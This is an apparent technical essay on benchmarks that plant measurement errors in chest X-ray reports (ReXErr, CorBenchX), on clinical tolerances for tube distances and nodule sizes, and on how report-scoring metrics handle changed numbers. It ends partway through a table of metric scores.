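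Suppose, using invented frequencies, that 10% of reports mention a measurement, 40% a device and 80% a location. The weights are then 10, 2.5 and 1.25. For a report with all three tags, the weights of the four possible error types add up to 10 + 2 × 2.5 + 1.25 = 16.25. The probability of a measurement error is therefore 10 ÷ 16.25, or about 62%, compared with 25% if the four types were equally likely. The description of the released dataset mentions only a random choice among the types that fit the report, so the weights may not apply to the public files.

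Weighting can't supply measurements that the reports don't contain. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Heiman and colleagues used for FactCheXcker, the most common measurement was a distance for a breathing tube, and only 137 of 2,288 reports (6%) gave one.

GPT-4o then receives the report with instructions for the three chosen types of error, plus general instructions to insert as many errors as possible, in every sentence if it can, but no more than one per sentence. "Three errors per report" therefore means three *types* of error, and the number of altered sentences can be much higher. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the test portion of the released data to evaluate an automatic judge of reports. Of the 19,513 sentences kept for that evaluation, 8,723 (45%) contained a planted error.

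In the last step, a second language model, Llama 3.1, matches each sentence in the altered report to its original and labels the type of error. The labels are therefore Llama 3.1's interpretation of the first model's edits rather than a record of them.

### The rules for changing a measurement

Under the instructions for "change measurement", GPT-4o can either swap the unit or change the value. In one example of a unit swap, advice to pull a feeding tube back by 10 cm is changed to 10 mm. In another, a nodule's size is changed from 4 mm to 4 cm. In the example of a value change, a breathing tube's reported distance above the carina is changed from 4.9 to 5.8 cm. According to the instructions, the new value should be "different but still reasonable".

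Several rules limit what GPT-4o can do:

- It must stay within the metric system, so centimetres can't become inches.
- It must not add a measurement to a report that has none.
- It must leave times of day alone.
- It must never change the unit and the value together. A distance of 4.9 mm may become 4.9 cm or 6.7 mm, but not 6.7 cm.

Rao and colleagues don't give a reason for the last rule, but it usefully prevents GPT-4o from planting an equivalent rewriting, such as 4.3 cm to 43 mm, as an "error". The general prompt also forbids any rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged. ReXErr therefore has no equivalent rewritings of measurements, and a tester who wants to know whether a system overreacts to them has to add them.

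#### Numbers changed under other names

Some edits that change a number fall outside the measurement category. "Change position of device" often alters a distance too. Its examples include moving a breathing tube from 4.9 to 3.5 cm above the carina and from 5 to 1 cm. In another, the original gives no distance, only that the tube is in an appropriate position, and the altered version puts it 2.5 cm above the carina. The added distance is a numerical hallucination, and the rules for "change measurement" forbid such additions.

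Errors in ReXErr's language group can also alter numbers. Its example of confusing words that sound alike changes "four mm" to "for mm" in a sentence about the gap left by a collapsed lung. Counting only the "change measurement" errors therefore understates how many numbers ReXErr alters.

### How many measurement edits the dataset contains

Rao and colleagues report measurement errors in 5.9% of the training reports, 6.1% of the validation reports and 7.0% of the test reports. These percentages probably count the reports for which the software chose a measurement error, whether or not GPT-4o made one. The three content errors are each listed at 33.3% and the four language errors at 25.0%, exactly what a random choice produces, and Rao and colleagues call the frequencies "projected".

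GPT-4o often skipped a requested error and inserted a simpler one, so the team marked three types as priorities: invented findings, findings rewritten as absent, and contradictions. Measurement errors were not among them. *ReXErr-v1* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns users that a report may lack some of the errors listed for it.

Going by the sentence labels, measurement edits also seem rarer than expected from the percentages. In the test portion, Huang, Yang and colleagues counted 67 sentences labelled "change measurement" and 438 labelled "change position of device". The software had chosen the position error 2.7 times as often as the measurement error, but the position label is 6.5 times as common as the measurement label. GPT-4o may have skipped measurement edits, or Llama may have labelled changed tube distances as changed positions. Reports with several devices may also have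 given GPT-4o more positions to change.

The judge that Huang, Yang and colleagues tested had the original report for comparison and caught 60 of 67 sentences (90%). With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

A tester can find more numeric edits by ignoring the labels. The released files put each altered sentence next to its original, so a short program can compare them and keep the pairs that differ only in numbers or units. These would include tube distances that the dataset labels as device position. The tester would still need to check the pairs by hand, because some sentences are matched with the wrong original and some altered reports are incomplete, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

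#### What the plausibility check covers

A clinician compared 100 randomly chosen reports with their altered versions and judged 83 of the altered versions plausible, meaning that a radiologist or a model could realistically have made the errors. The other 17 contained errors that did not make sense in context.

The 83% applies to all error types together. If the sample resembled the rest of the dataset, only about six or seven of the 100 reports were supposed to contain a measurement error, and each of those also had errors of two other types. The 83% is therefore almost no evidence of whether the altered measurements were believable. The dataset includes the clinician's comments on the implausible reports, so anyone with access could check how many of those comments concern numbers.

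### How large the edits are

Two years before ReXErr, *RRED* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2022) planted errors in MIMIC-CXR reports using fixed rules instead of a language model. It finds a number followed by a unit, then changes one or the other with equal probability. The unit changes include centimetres to millimetres and millimetres to metres. The value changes misplace or remove the decimal point, for example turning 8.25 into 82.5.

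People also transpose numbers, misplace decimal commas, make calculation mistakes and use the wrong units. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* prompted models to look for these errors. The table compares several kinds of edit by the ratio of the new length to the old one. Its examples of transposed digits and equivalent rewriting are invented.

| Edit | Example | New length ÷ old length | Where it occurs |
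|---|---|---|---|
| Unit swap, cm to mm | 10 cm → 10 mm | 0.1 | ReXErr, RRED |
| Unit swap, mm to cm | 4 mm → 4 cm | 10 | ReXErr |
| Unit swap, mm to m | 4 mm → 4 m | 1,000 | RRED |
| Misplaced decimal point | 8.25 → 82.5 | 10 | RRED |
| Value change | 4.9 cm → 5.8 cm | 1.18 | ReXErr |
| Value change | 1 mm → 2 mm | 2 | ReXErr |
| Value change filed under device position | 4.9 cm → 3.5 cm | 0.71 | ReXErr |
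| Transposed digits | 4.3 cm → 3.4 cm | 0.79 | Neither |
| Added number | "appropriate position" → 2.5 cm | none | ReXErr |
| Equivalent rewriting | 4.3 cm → 43 mm | 1 | Neither |

Changing 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm increases the value by 0.9 cm, or 18%. Swapping the unit instead would put the same tube 4.9 mm above the carina, a difference of 4.4 cm. Ratios are easier to compare than percentages here, because a tenfold error is a 90% decrease when centimetres become millimetres but a 900% increase when millimetres become centimetres.

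Missing a value change is a different kind of mistake from missing a unit swap. The 0.9 cm difference in the example is about the average error of CarinaNet+, FactCheXcker's measuring tool. Ignoring a difference of this size might be a reasonable allowance for imprecise measurement, but imprecision doesn't justify ignoring a tenfold error from a unit swap.

Unit swaps are also easier to spot than plausible value changes when there is no evidence about the patient. Radiologists usually call a lesion wider than 3 cm a mass, so the phrase "4 cm nodule" looks odd. If 4.9 cm is changed to 5.8 cm, the new value is just as believable, and only the image or the original report can show that it's wrong.

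ReXErr gives both kinds of edit the same label and leaves the choice between them to GPT-4o. A single detection rate for "change measurement" therefore depends on what share of the edits are unit swaps. A detector that caught every unit swap and no value changes would score 80% if four-fifths of the edits were unit swaps, and 20% if one-fifth were. All the examples from Min and colleagues are errors of tenfold or more, so a result from their data can't show whether a detector catches smaller errors.

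### The 4.3 cm that stayed in the impression

One of the sample reports in Rao and colleagues' paper shows a more serious problem. In the original, the findings say that a newly placed breathing tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina, and the impression repeats the distance. The software chose three types of error for this report: a changed measurement, a finding rewritten as absent, and a typing error. GPT-4o made these edits:

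| Part of the report | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina | Tube ends 4.3 **mm** above the carina |
| Impression, point 1 | Severe acute pulmonary edema | **No** pulmonary edema |
| Impression, point 2 | Endotracheal tube, 4.3 cm above the carina | **Endotrakheal** tube, 4.3 cm above the carina |

GPT-4o changed the distance in the findings but not in the impression, so the report contradicts itself. The prompt may have caused this, because it allows only one error per sentence and the sentence in the impression already had the misspelling. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and say their method doesn't always keep the findings and the impression consistent. They don't say how often this happens.

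The leftover distance matters because it lets a detector find the error without knowing where the tube is. A simple rule could convert every distance given for the tube to millimetres and flag the report if the results differ. The table shows what this rule would do in four cases.

| Findings | Impression | True distance | Where the error is | Does the rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.3 cm | nowhere | no |
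| 4.3 mm | 4.3 cm | 4.3 cm | findings | yes |
| 4.3 mm | 4.3 cm | 4.3 mm | impression | yes |
| 4.3 mm | 4.3 mm | 4.3 cm | both | no |

The second and third cases have identical text, so the rule can't identify which number is wrong. It also doesn't detect the error in the fourth case, where the report is wrong throughout. If every altered report in a test had a leftover, the rule would detect 100% of the errors, even though it would detect none in reports that repeat a wrong distance consistently.

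Leftover original values also distort tests of metrics that score an altered report against the original. If one distance differs and another still matches, the score may fall less than it would if both had changed, making the metric seem less sensitive to measurements than it is.

A contradiction between findings and impression is a fair test if the tester intends it. Min and colleagues wanted a detector for mistakes that radiologists make when writing the impression, so they altered only that section. Every numerical error in their data therefore contradicts the unchanged findings by design. Success on this test shows that a detector can compare two parts of a report, which is useful, but not that it can recognise a false measurement.

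### Later datasets and studies

In *CorBenchX*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) fixed some of ReXErr's problems. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to plant errors in 26,326 MIMIC-CXR reports. Of these, 24,146 contain one error and the rest contain two or three. For each error, the dataset records the original words, the altered words, the error type and a short explanation. People inspected every report for misplaced or implausible errors, scripts then checked that each report had the intended number of edits, and people reviewed the results again.

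Zou and colleagues criticise ReXErr for putting three errors in every report, unlike real reports, and for risking errors that contradict each other. The sample report above supports the second criticism. They also say, wrongly, that ReXErr doesn't include confusions of left and right. Its instructions for "change location" give "right" to "left" as an example.

CorBenchX is less useful for testing measurements because it has no category for them. Unit errors share a class called "other" with punctuation mistakes, and that class makes up 1,512 of 29,448 errors, or about 5%. Also, if the model is allowed only one edit per report, a distance that appears in both the findings and the impression can be changed in one and keep its original value in the other.

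Several studies use ReXErr to test software that compares a report with a reference. *RadOT-Eval* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 2,708 altered reports with its original and, as a control, 2,708 unaltered reports with themselves. Its metric rated the altered report as worse in 99% of pairs. This is a weak test, since a program that only checked whether two texts were identical would score close to 100%. Liu and colleagues treat it as a limited stress test. They do not use the number or type of planted errors to measure severity, because the labels describe what ReXErr inserted, not how radiologists would judge the report.

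*RadSEM* (2026) has a better control. It compares five versions of a report with the original. The first keeps the meaning but changes the wording and organisation, and the other four contain increasingly serious errors. All five also have words replaced by synonyms, so a metric can't pass just by detecting that the text has changed. To pass, it must give the first version the highest score and each later version a lower score than the one before. The levels are based on changes in meaning generally, not the size of a numerical error, but the same design would work for measurements.

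### Building a better test set

None of these datasets was made mainly to test measurements. A dataset made for that purpose would need at least four things, some of which are already available in published work.

Each report should contain only one edit, so that the tester knows what caused a detector to flag it. If a report contains a wrong distance, a missing finding and a misspelling, the detector could be reacting to any of the three. The tester should also have a record of the old and new values, the units, the object and every place where the number appears. Most CorBenchX reports contain one edit and come with a record of the altered words. In ReXErr, the tester has to reconstruct the edit from pairs of sentences.

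An edit should change every mention of the measurement. This is design advice, since none of the datasets described here guarantees it. Repeated numbers are easy to find, but other statements may also depend on the number. A report might say that a nodule "grew by 4 mm", that a tube is "in satisfactory position" or that someone should pull it back by 2 cm. Changing all of these would turn one edit into several, so it's safer to choose reports in which nothing else depends on the number.

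Detectors that read only the report have difficulty catching a false number that is used consistently. If every mention of a 4.9 cm measurement is changed to 5.8 cm, the text contains no evidence of the error, and a detector can flag it only by chance. Testing these detectors requires a separate group of reports with deliberate contradictions, and the results for the two groups should not be averaged.

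Each report with a wrong number needs a control that rewrites the original measurement in an equivalent form. If the original measurement is 4.3 cm, for example, the control is 43 mm and the wrong version could be 4.3 mm. A detector that flags both equally often is responding to the unusual form, not to a wrong distance. RadSEM's first level is a published control of this kind for wording, and the measurement version extends the same idea.

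The unaltered reports also need checking. When Min and colleagues ran their detector on the original MIMIC-CXR reports, it flagged 408. A radiologist reviewed 100 of those and confirmed a discrepancy between findings and conclusion in 81. If a test set labels such a report as correct, detecting its error counts as a false alarm.

Testing a system with errors of several sizes can show the smallest error it detects. The table lists possible versions of the tube sentence, each used in both the findings and the impression.

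| Version | Distance | New length ÷ old length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 cm | 1 |
| Equivalent rewriting | 43 mm | 1 |
| Small value change | 4.7 cm | 1.1 |
| Medium value change | 5.2 cm | 1.2 |
| Large value change | 8.6 cm | 2 |
| Unit swap | 4.3 mm | 0.1 |
| The same length in centimetres | 0.43 cm | 0.1 |

A metric should score the first two versions equally, and likewise the last two. If it penalises 4.3 mm but not 0.43 cm, its score depends on the changed unit and not on the length. The set should include decreases as well as increases, because a tube that is too low carries different risks from one that is too high.

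The set also needs enough measurements. ReXErr starts from all kinds of reports and ends up with few numeric edits, but a tester interested in numbers can select only reports that contain measurements. A detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 67 examples and about 3 points with 400. Each step size needs its own sample, but one report can supply all seven versions in the table, so 400 suitable reports would be enough for every step.

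Even then, the errors would be artificial. Rao and colleagues warn that ReXErr inserts mistakes typical of AI models into reports written by people, so its errors are less representative than they would be in generated reports. They advise against using it as the only benchmark. A tester could reduce the mismatch by making the same edits in generated reports, after checking each measurement against the image.

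## How far off must a measurement be to count as an error?

If a tube lies 4.3 cm above the carina and a model writes 4.7 cm, whether that is an error depends partly on how precisely anyone can measure the tube's position. The "true" value in a test is usually another measurement, and a second radiologist might have produced a different one. Artificial objects are an exception because their exact size can be known, unlike that of a nodule in a living patient. In *Comparison of 1D, 2D and 3D Nodule Sizing Methods by Radiologists*, Lu and Fenimore asked six radiologists to size 10 synthetic nodules inside a phantom, a stand-in for the human chest, to estimate the bias in their measurements.

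### How much radiologists differ

In *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments of Small Lung Nodule* (Zacharias and Svahn, 2024), three radiologists measured 26 solid lung nodules, each roughly 3 to 10 mm wide, on CT. Each nodule was marked electronically so that the radiologists all measured the same ones. Their manual measurements, rounded to the nearest millimetre, still differed for 17 of the 26 nodules, and by 2 mm for five of them.

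The radiologists disagreed partly because they measured in different places. Each searched the scan from several directions for the longest diameter, and in about half of the cases they didn't all choose the same plane. When software drew the outline and the radiologists only corrected it, they disagreed on nine nodules instead of 17, and only one of those differences reached 2 mm.

Other researchers report 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two readers. *Intra- and Inter-Reader Variations in Lung Nodule Measurements* gives these limits as percentages of the longest diameter:

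| Position of the nodule | Two readers | One reader measuring twice |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by lung | −8.3% to 4.1% | −3.6% to 2.9% |
| Next to a blood vessel | −13.7% to 8.4% | −9.7% to 6.7% |
| Next to the lung's lining | −10.2% to 9.8% | −5.7% to 5.6% |

*Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* found much wider limits, from −2.9 to 2.6 mm, when two radiologists measured 14 nodules with software assistance. For an 8 mm nodule, that is about a third of the diameter in either direction, while the widest limit in the table, 13.7%, would be only 1.1 mm. Fourteen nodules are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is a reason not to take a tolerance from a single study.

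Errors also accumulate when doctors compare two scans. The same two radiologists agreed in only nine of the 14 cases on whether a nodule had grown by more than 1.5 mm, barely better than chance. They agreed in 12 cases on whether its volume had grown by at least 25%.

### A breathing tube that moves

A breathing tube's distance from the carina can change without anyone adjusting the tube. The tube is fixed at the mouth, so bending the neck forward usually pushes the tip down and tilting the head back usually pulls it up. *Characteristics of lower airway parameters in an adult Asian population* summarizes earlier studies in which the average distance fell by 0.6 to 1.9 cm when the neck bent forward and rose by 0.6 to 2.7 cm when it bent back. *Impact of changes in head position during head and neck surgery* reports that the distance in 172 children averaged 4.33 cm with the head in a neutral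 position, 3.39 cm with it fully bent forward, and 5.43 cm with it tilted back.

Doctors can't fully predict which way the tube's tip will move in an individual patient. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Head rotation, flexion, and extension alter endotracheal tube position*, looked through the tube with a thin camera and found that bending the neck forward moved the tip towards the carina in all 46 adults and children. In *Endotracheal tube displacement during head and neck movements* (2016), the same movement lowered the tip in only 38 of 50 adults. In two of the 50, the tube entered the right lung's main airway after the head was tilted back, which normally raises the tip.

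In newborns, the carina moves as well. *Strategies to Improve Neonatal Intubation Safety by Preventing Endobronchial Placement* reports that it moves 1 to 2 cm during breathing, and staff generally can't time the X-ray to a particular point in the breath.

A model that misreads an X-ray has made an error even if the tube can move, because the image shows the tube at one moment. Movement matters when a tester compares measurements from different moments. *Size of Pediatric Tracheostomy Tube and Predictors of Postoperative Complications* reports the distance from the carina to the end of breathing tubes inserted through children's necks. The distance averaged 12.6 mm when measured with a camera in the operating room and 18.2 mm on an X-ray after surgery, and the two sets of measurements were not significantly correlated. The tubes may have moved, or the methods may differ. Either way, the camera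 measurements would be a poor reference for checking a model's readings of the X-rays.

### Sizes at which care changes

Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, in *Recommendations for measuring pulmonary nodules at CT*, explain that guidelines for managing lung nodules depend on size or change in size. Their statement comes from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists whose 2017 follow-up guidelines are still in use. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, gives these recommendations for a single solid nodule found by chance:

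| Average diameter | Next step |
|---|---|
| Under 6 mm, no risk factors | No follow-up needed |
| Under 6 mm, with risk factors | CT at 12 months |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6 to 12 months |
| 8 mm or more | Referral to a specialist nodule clinic |

An 8 mm nodule fits two rows because the review defines one as "6 to 8 mm" and the next as "8 mm or larger". Radiologists usually report whole millimetres, so this overlap will come up often, and a tester who writes a scoring program has to choose a row.

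The size in the table is the average of the nodule's long and short axes, rounded to the nearest millimetre, as North York General Hospital's *Fleischner Society 2017 Guidelines* (2024) specifies. Rounding before averaging can change the result. A nodule of 6.5 by 4.4 mm has an average diameter of 5.45 mm, which rounds to 5 mm. Zacharias and Svahn round each axis first in their worked example. That would give 7 and 4 mm, with an average of 5.5 mm, which rounds to 6 mm. The same measurements could therefore put the nodule on either side of the limit.

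The right follow-up also depends on which part of the nodule was measured and on the patient. If a nodule has a solid part and a hazy part, the solid part determines the next step. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* gives the example of a 17 mm nodule with a 5 mm solid part, which doctors manage as a nodule under 6 mm. A model that reported 17 mm as the size of the solid part would change the patient's care, even though it copied a real measurement. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules* adds that the clinician must judge whether the patient's risk of lung cancer is low or high. The guidelines don't apply to cancer screening, or to patients who already have cancer or a weakened immune system.

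For patients receiving cancer treatment, the important thresholds are for changes in tumour size. A widely used standard, Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors (RECIST) version 1.1, is based on the total diameter of selected tumours. A fall of at least 30% from the starting total counts as a partial response. A rise of at least 20% from the lowest total so far counts as progression, provided that the total has also grown by at least 5 mm. If the starting total was 50 mm, a later total of 35 mm is a partial response but 36 mm is not, so a 1 mm error can change the classification. An error in the starting total can also change it. If a report gives that total as 52 mm instead of 50 mm, 36 mm becomes a partial response.

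#### The accepted range for a breathing tube

For adults, *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* gives the same 3 to 7 cm range that Heiman and colleagues used to test FactCheXcker. The range applies when the neck is in a neutral position, and it lets the tip move either way without leaving the windpipe. Other sources are stricter. *Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* calls 5 cm ideal and allows about 2 cm of movement each way, while Radiology Masterclass' *The tip of an endotracheal tube (ET tube) should be located in* gives 5 to 7 cm.

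A misplaced tube is more often too low than too high. *Women are at greater risk than men for malpositioning of the endotracheal* reports that X-rays after emergency intubation showed that 42 of 271 tubes were misplaced, and 33 of those 42 ended less than 2 cm from the carina.

### Three changed numbers

ReXErr's value change raises the tube tip's distance above the carina from 4.9 to 5.8 cm. Both distances are between 3 and 7 cm, so under that range the tube's placement category stays the same. If bending the neck lowered the tip by 1.9 cm, the largest average in the earlier studies, the tip would end at 3.0 or 3.9 cm, still clear of the carina. But under Radiology Masterclass's range of 5 to 7 cm, 4.9 cm is slightly too low and 5.8 cm is correct. A tester needs to choose a range before scoring, because that choice can determine whether an edit changes the category.

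If the tip is 4.3 mm above the carina instead of 4.3 cm, even the smallest average movement in those studies, 0.6 cm, would push it into one lung's airway and leave the other lung poorly ventilated. A tube at 4.3 cm that moved down by 1.9 cm would still be 2.4 cm above the carina.

The harm from this unit swap depends on which measurement is correct. If the tube is 4.3 mm above the carina but the report gives 4.3 cm, the report gives a doctor no reason to move a dangerously low tube. If the tube is 4.3 cm above the carina but the report gives 4.3 mm, a doctor who trusts it might pull a well-placed tube back by 4 cm, leaving it too high at 8.3 cm. A doctor who looks at the X-ray first would probably notice either mistake.

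For a nodule, a much smaller change can be enough. Suppose a patient with no risk factors has a single solid nodule that averages 5 mm, but the report lists it as 6 mm. The recommendation changes from no follow-up to another CT scan in 6 to 12 months. If a 6 mm nodule is instead reported as 5 mm, the patient could miss that scan. Yet the radiologists' measurements differed by more than 1 mm for five of Zacharias and Svahn's nodules.

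Changing 12 mm to 18 mm is an error six times as large as the 1 mm error, but it matters less for the first decision, since both sizes call for referral to a specialist clinic. It could still affect later decisions, because the probability of cancer rises with size and the formulas that specialists use to estimate it include the diameter.

### Four ways to set a tolerance

The simplest rule is to allow errors up to a *fixed distance*. Heiman and colleagues counted a tube distance as a failure if it was wrong by more than 1.5 cm. That limit would be too loose for nodules, because it would accept 15 mm for a true 5 mm. A possible limit for nodules is 1.5 mm, the growth that *Navigating pulmonary nodules* treats as significant after allowing for variation in manual measurements.

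A percentage tolerance allows a larger absolute error for a larger object. *RadSight* uses such a tolerance in a benchmark that asks models about lesion features. A language model, Qwen3-Max, converts the answer and the reference to the same unit before scoring, so 43 mm should get full marks when the reference is 4.3 cm. An error of up to 10% gets full marks, an error between 10% and 30% gets half marks, and a larger error gets none.

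Under a *threshold crossing* rule, a stated value counts as an error only if it would change the recommended care, regardless of how far off it is. The fourth option is a *clinician's judgement* of each difference. For example, radiologists rated the planted errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, a test of scoring metrics.

The table applies all four to the same pairs of values, using the 3 to 7 cm range for tubes and the limits of 6 and 8 mm for nodules. The nodules are single and solid, in patients without risk factors. The last column is an illustration based on the guidelines, not on clinicians' ratings.

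| Reference → stated value | Fixed distance (1.5 cm for tubes, 1.5 mm for nodules) | *RadSight*'s percentage rule | Threshold crossing | Likely clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, 4.9 → 5.8 cm | Accept | Half marks (18%) | Accept | Minor |
| Tube, 4.3 cm → 4.3 mm | Error | No marks (90%) | Error | Serious |
| Tube, 2.9 → 3.1 cm | Accept | Full marks (7%) | Error | Minor, but check the tube |
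| Tube, 3.1 → 6.9 cm | Error | No marks (123%) | Accept | Serious |
| Nodule, 5 → 6 mm | Accept | Half marks (20%) | Error | Leads to an extra scan |
| Nodule, 12 → 18 mm | Error | No marks (50%) | Accept | Significant |
| Nodule, 25 → 27 mm | Error | Full marks (8%) | Accept | Minor |

All four clearly agree only on the unit swap. The disagreements come from different weaknesses in the rules.

The threshold rule is too sensitive near a limit and too lenient elsewhere. It penalises 3.1 cm when the true distance is 2.9 cm, although two careful readers could easily differ by that much. It also accepts 6.9 cm when the true distance is 3.1 cm, a difference that would matter to a doctor about to turn the patient. Bending the neck could bring a tube at 3.1 cm to within about 1 cm of the carina, while a tube at 6.9 cm would stay well above it.

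*RadSight*'s percentages are strict for small nodules. If both values are whole millimetres, the smallest possible disagreement is 1 mm, which is 33% of a 3 mm nodule and scores zero, or 11% of a 9 mm nodule and scores half marks. A 1 mm difference gets full marks only if the reference is at least 10 mm. Most of the nodules in Zacharias and Svahn's study were smaller than this, so if one radiologist's measurements had been the reference, the others would have lost marks for ordinary disagreement. For example, a 2 mm difference on a 6 mm nodule would have scored zero.

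The same rule treats all large errors alike. For a 10 mm nodule, answers of 14 mm and 10 cm both score zero, so the average score can't show whether a model tends to be 40% off or makes tenfold errors. *RadSight* also gives half marks for the word "millimetric" when the reference is 6 mm, the same as for an answer of 7 mm, but a doctor couldn't use that word to decide whether the patient needs a scan.

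Clinicians can take into account the patient's risk, the position of the neck and the reason for the scan. But their judgements are slow to collect, and they will disagree about borderline cases just as they do about measurements.

A sensible compromise is to report separately how large the errors are compared with ordinary disagreement between radiologists, and how often they change the recommended care. The second result also needs a human baseline. If two radiologists put the same nodule on opposite sides of 6 mm in 10% of cases, a model that disagrees with a radiologist in this way in 12% of cases is doing about as well as they are. The same 12% would look alarming if radiologists were assumed never to disagree.

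These tolerances apply when a model measures an image. When it summarises text that gives a distance of 4.9 cm, uncertainty about the tube's position doesn't justify writing 5.8 cm, though a tester might accept rounding to 5 cm.

### The reference report as an answer key

Most of the rules above need a reference value, which testers usually take from the radiologist's report. Even a carefully measured value may not suit the test.

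The reported value may be rounded. A nodule reported as 6 mm could measure anything from 5.5 to just under 6.5 mm. If a radiologist rounds to whole centimetres and reports a tube as 3 cm above the carina, the tube could be at 2.6 cm, outside the accepted range, or at 3.4 cm, inside it. A model that correctly writes 2.6 cm would then fail the threshold test.

The reference and the model may also follow different conventions. When a reference gives two dimensions and a model gives one, *RadSight* compares the answer with the larger dimension. One of its examples has a reference of 1.9 by 0.5 cm. If that were a lung nodule, its size under the Fleischner guidelines would be the average, 1.2 cm. A model that followed the guidelines and answered 1.2 cm would score zero because its answer is 37% below the larger dimension. *A new framework for pulmonary nodules* (McIntosh, 2026) describes an update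 to the Fleischner Society's glossary that includes new terminology for defining nodule size, so reports from different years may also use the word "size" differently.

The radiology report often gives no number. A radiologist may write "small nodule" or "tube in satisfactory position", so there is no value to check a model's stated size or distance against. *RadSight* avoids this problem by asking only about features that the report states explicitly. Its score therefore covers only the lesions that radiologists chose to measure, which may be larger or more worrying than the rest.

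The scoring also encourages guessing. When the reference contains a value, *RadSight* gives no marks for declining to answer or for a wildly wrong number. A model that can't detect the lesion clearly therefore loses nothing by inventing a size, and its guess will sometimes be within 30% of the reference by luck.

Some testers judge a tube's position by anatomical landmarks, so they don't need to know the scale of the image. For *CLiP*, annotators classed a breathing tube as normal if its tip was above the top of the aortic arch, the curve of the body's main artery, or, if they couldn't see the arch clearly, more than two ribs above the carina. But the top of the arch is about 3 to 5 cm above the carina, so a tube at 3.5 cm could be within the 3 to 7 cm range and still be below the top of the arch. These labels can test whether a model recognises a low tube, but not whether a measurement such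 as "4.3 cm" is right.

Finally, the reference number may come from an earlier scan. Radiologists routinely compare new images with old ones, so a report may give both sizes or only the previous one, and software that extracts the old size produces a wrong reference value. The problem is harder to spot when a nodule looks unchanged, because the radiologist may write "stable 8 mm nodule" and repeat the old figure without measuring again. If the nodule now measures 9 mm, a model that reports 9 mm is off by 12.5% and gets half marks under *RadSight*'s rule, while a model that copies the old 8 mm gets full marks.

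## Do report metrics notice a changed measurement?

Developers rank models using metrics that score how closely generated reports match reference reports, and they sometimes train models on those scores. If a tenfold error in a measurement barely changes the score, the score gives them little reason to fix it.

### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics count the words that two texts share, so they can score a dangerous error higher than a harmless rewording. For example, "The endotracheal tube ends 4.3 cm above the carina" has nine words. Changing 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm puts the tube almost on the carina but keeps eight of those words, while changing it to 43 mm leaves the distance the same but keeps only seven.

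BLEU, a metric that researchers first built for machine translation, widens the gap because it also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. A changed word breaks every run that contains it. With "4.3 mm", six of the eight two-word runs still match, four of the seven three-word runs, and two of the six four-word runs. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares:

(8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) = 0.60

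With "43 mm", two neighbouring words change, and more runs break:

(7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.43

| Version | Distance in mm | Words kept | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 cm (reference) | 43 | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| 4.4 cm | 44 | 8 of 9 | 0.60 |
| 4.3 mm | 4.3 | 8 of 9 | 0.60 |
| 43 cm | 430 | 8 of 9 | 0.60 |
| 43 mm | 43 | 7 of 9 | 0.43 |

The three middle rows get the same score, although the first of them is off by only 1 mm and the other two are off by a factor of ten.

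The penalty is much smaller in a full report. If the sentence is in the middle of a 60-word report that otherwise matches the reference, BLEU is 0.96 for 4.3 mm and 0.94 for 43 mm. A model could get the distance wrong by a factor of ten in every such report and lose only 4% of its score.

### Labels, entities and lists of errors

Metrics designed for radiology compare medical content instead of raw words, but most of them have no good way to handle a number.

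CheXbert assigns each report a status for 14 predefined labels and checks whether the two reports' statuses agree. None of the labels records a distance, so the reports with 4.3 cm and 4.3 mm should get the same statuses and a perfect score.

RadGraph extracts medical terms and the relations between them from the generated and reference reports, then compares them. According to *ReEvalMed*, it is very sensitive to exact phrasing and can penalise rewordings that mean the same thing. If the extracted terms include the measurement, RadGraph can detect a change from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm, but it will also treat the equivalent 43 mm as a mismatch. RaTEScore also compares medical terms, and *ReEvalMed* criticises it for relying on surface matches.

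BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and compares those lists. Because "cm" and "mm" appear in nearly the same contexts, their lists are likely to be similar even though a centimeter is ten times as long as a millimeter.

GREEN uses a language model to list the errors in a generated report and calculates a score from the counts. A language model can recognise that 4.3 cm and 43 mm are equal, but none of GREEN's error categories is specifically for measurements. The categories, which come from the ReXVal collection, are a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. The model might classify a wrong tube distance as a location error and a wrong nodule size as a severity error, or it might list neither.

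### Harmful and harmless changes in ReEvalMed

*ReEvalMed* tests whether metrics can distinguish clinically significant errors from harmless differences. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, including location, severity, negation, and size or distance. Clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs, half of which contain a clinically significant error and half a harmless difference.

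The researchers measured discrimination as each metric's average score over the harmful pairs, and robustness as its average over the harmless pairs. A good metric has a low average on the harmful pairs and a high one on the harmless pairs. The table shows seven of the nine metrics they tested, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. ROUGE-L is another word-overlap metric.

| Metric | Harmful size or distance errors | All harmful errors | Harmless size or distance differences | All harmless differences |
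|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 91.6 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 95.8 | 87.9 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 99.1 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| CheXbert | 94.4 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 90.4 |
| RadGraph | 92.0 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
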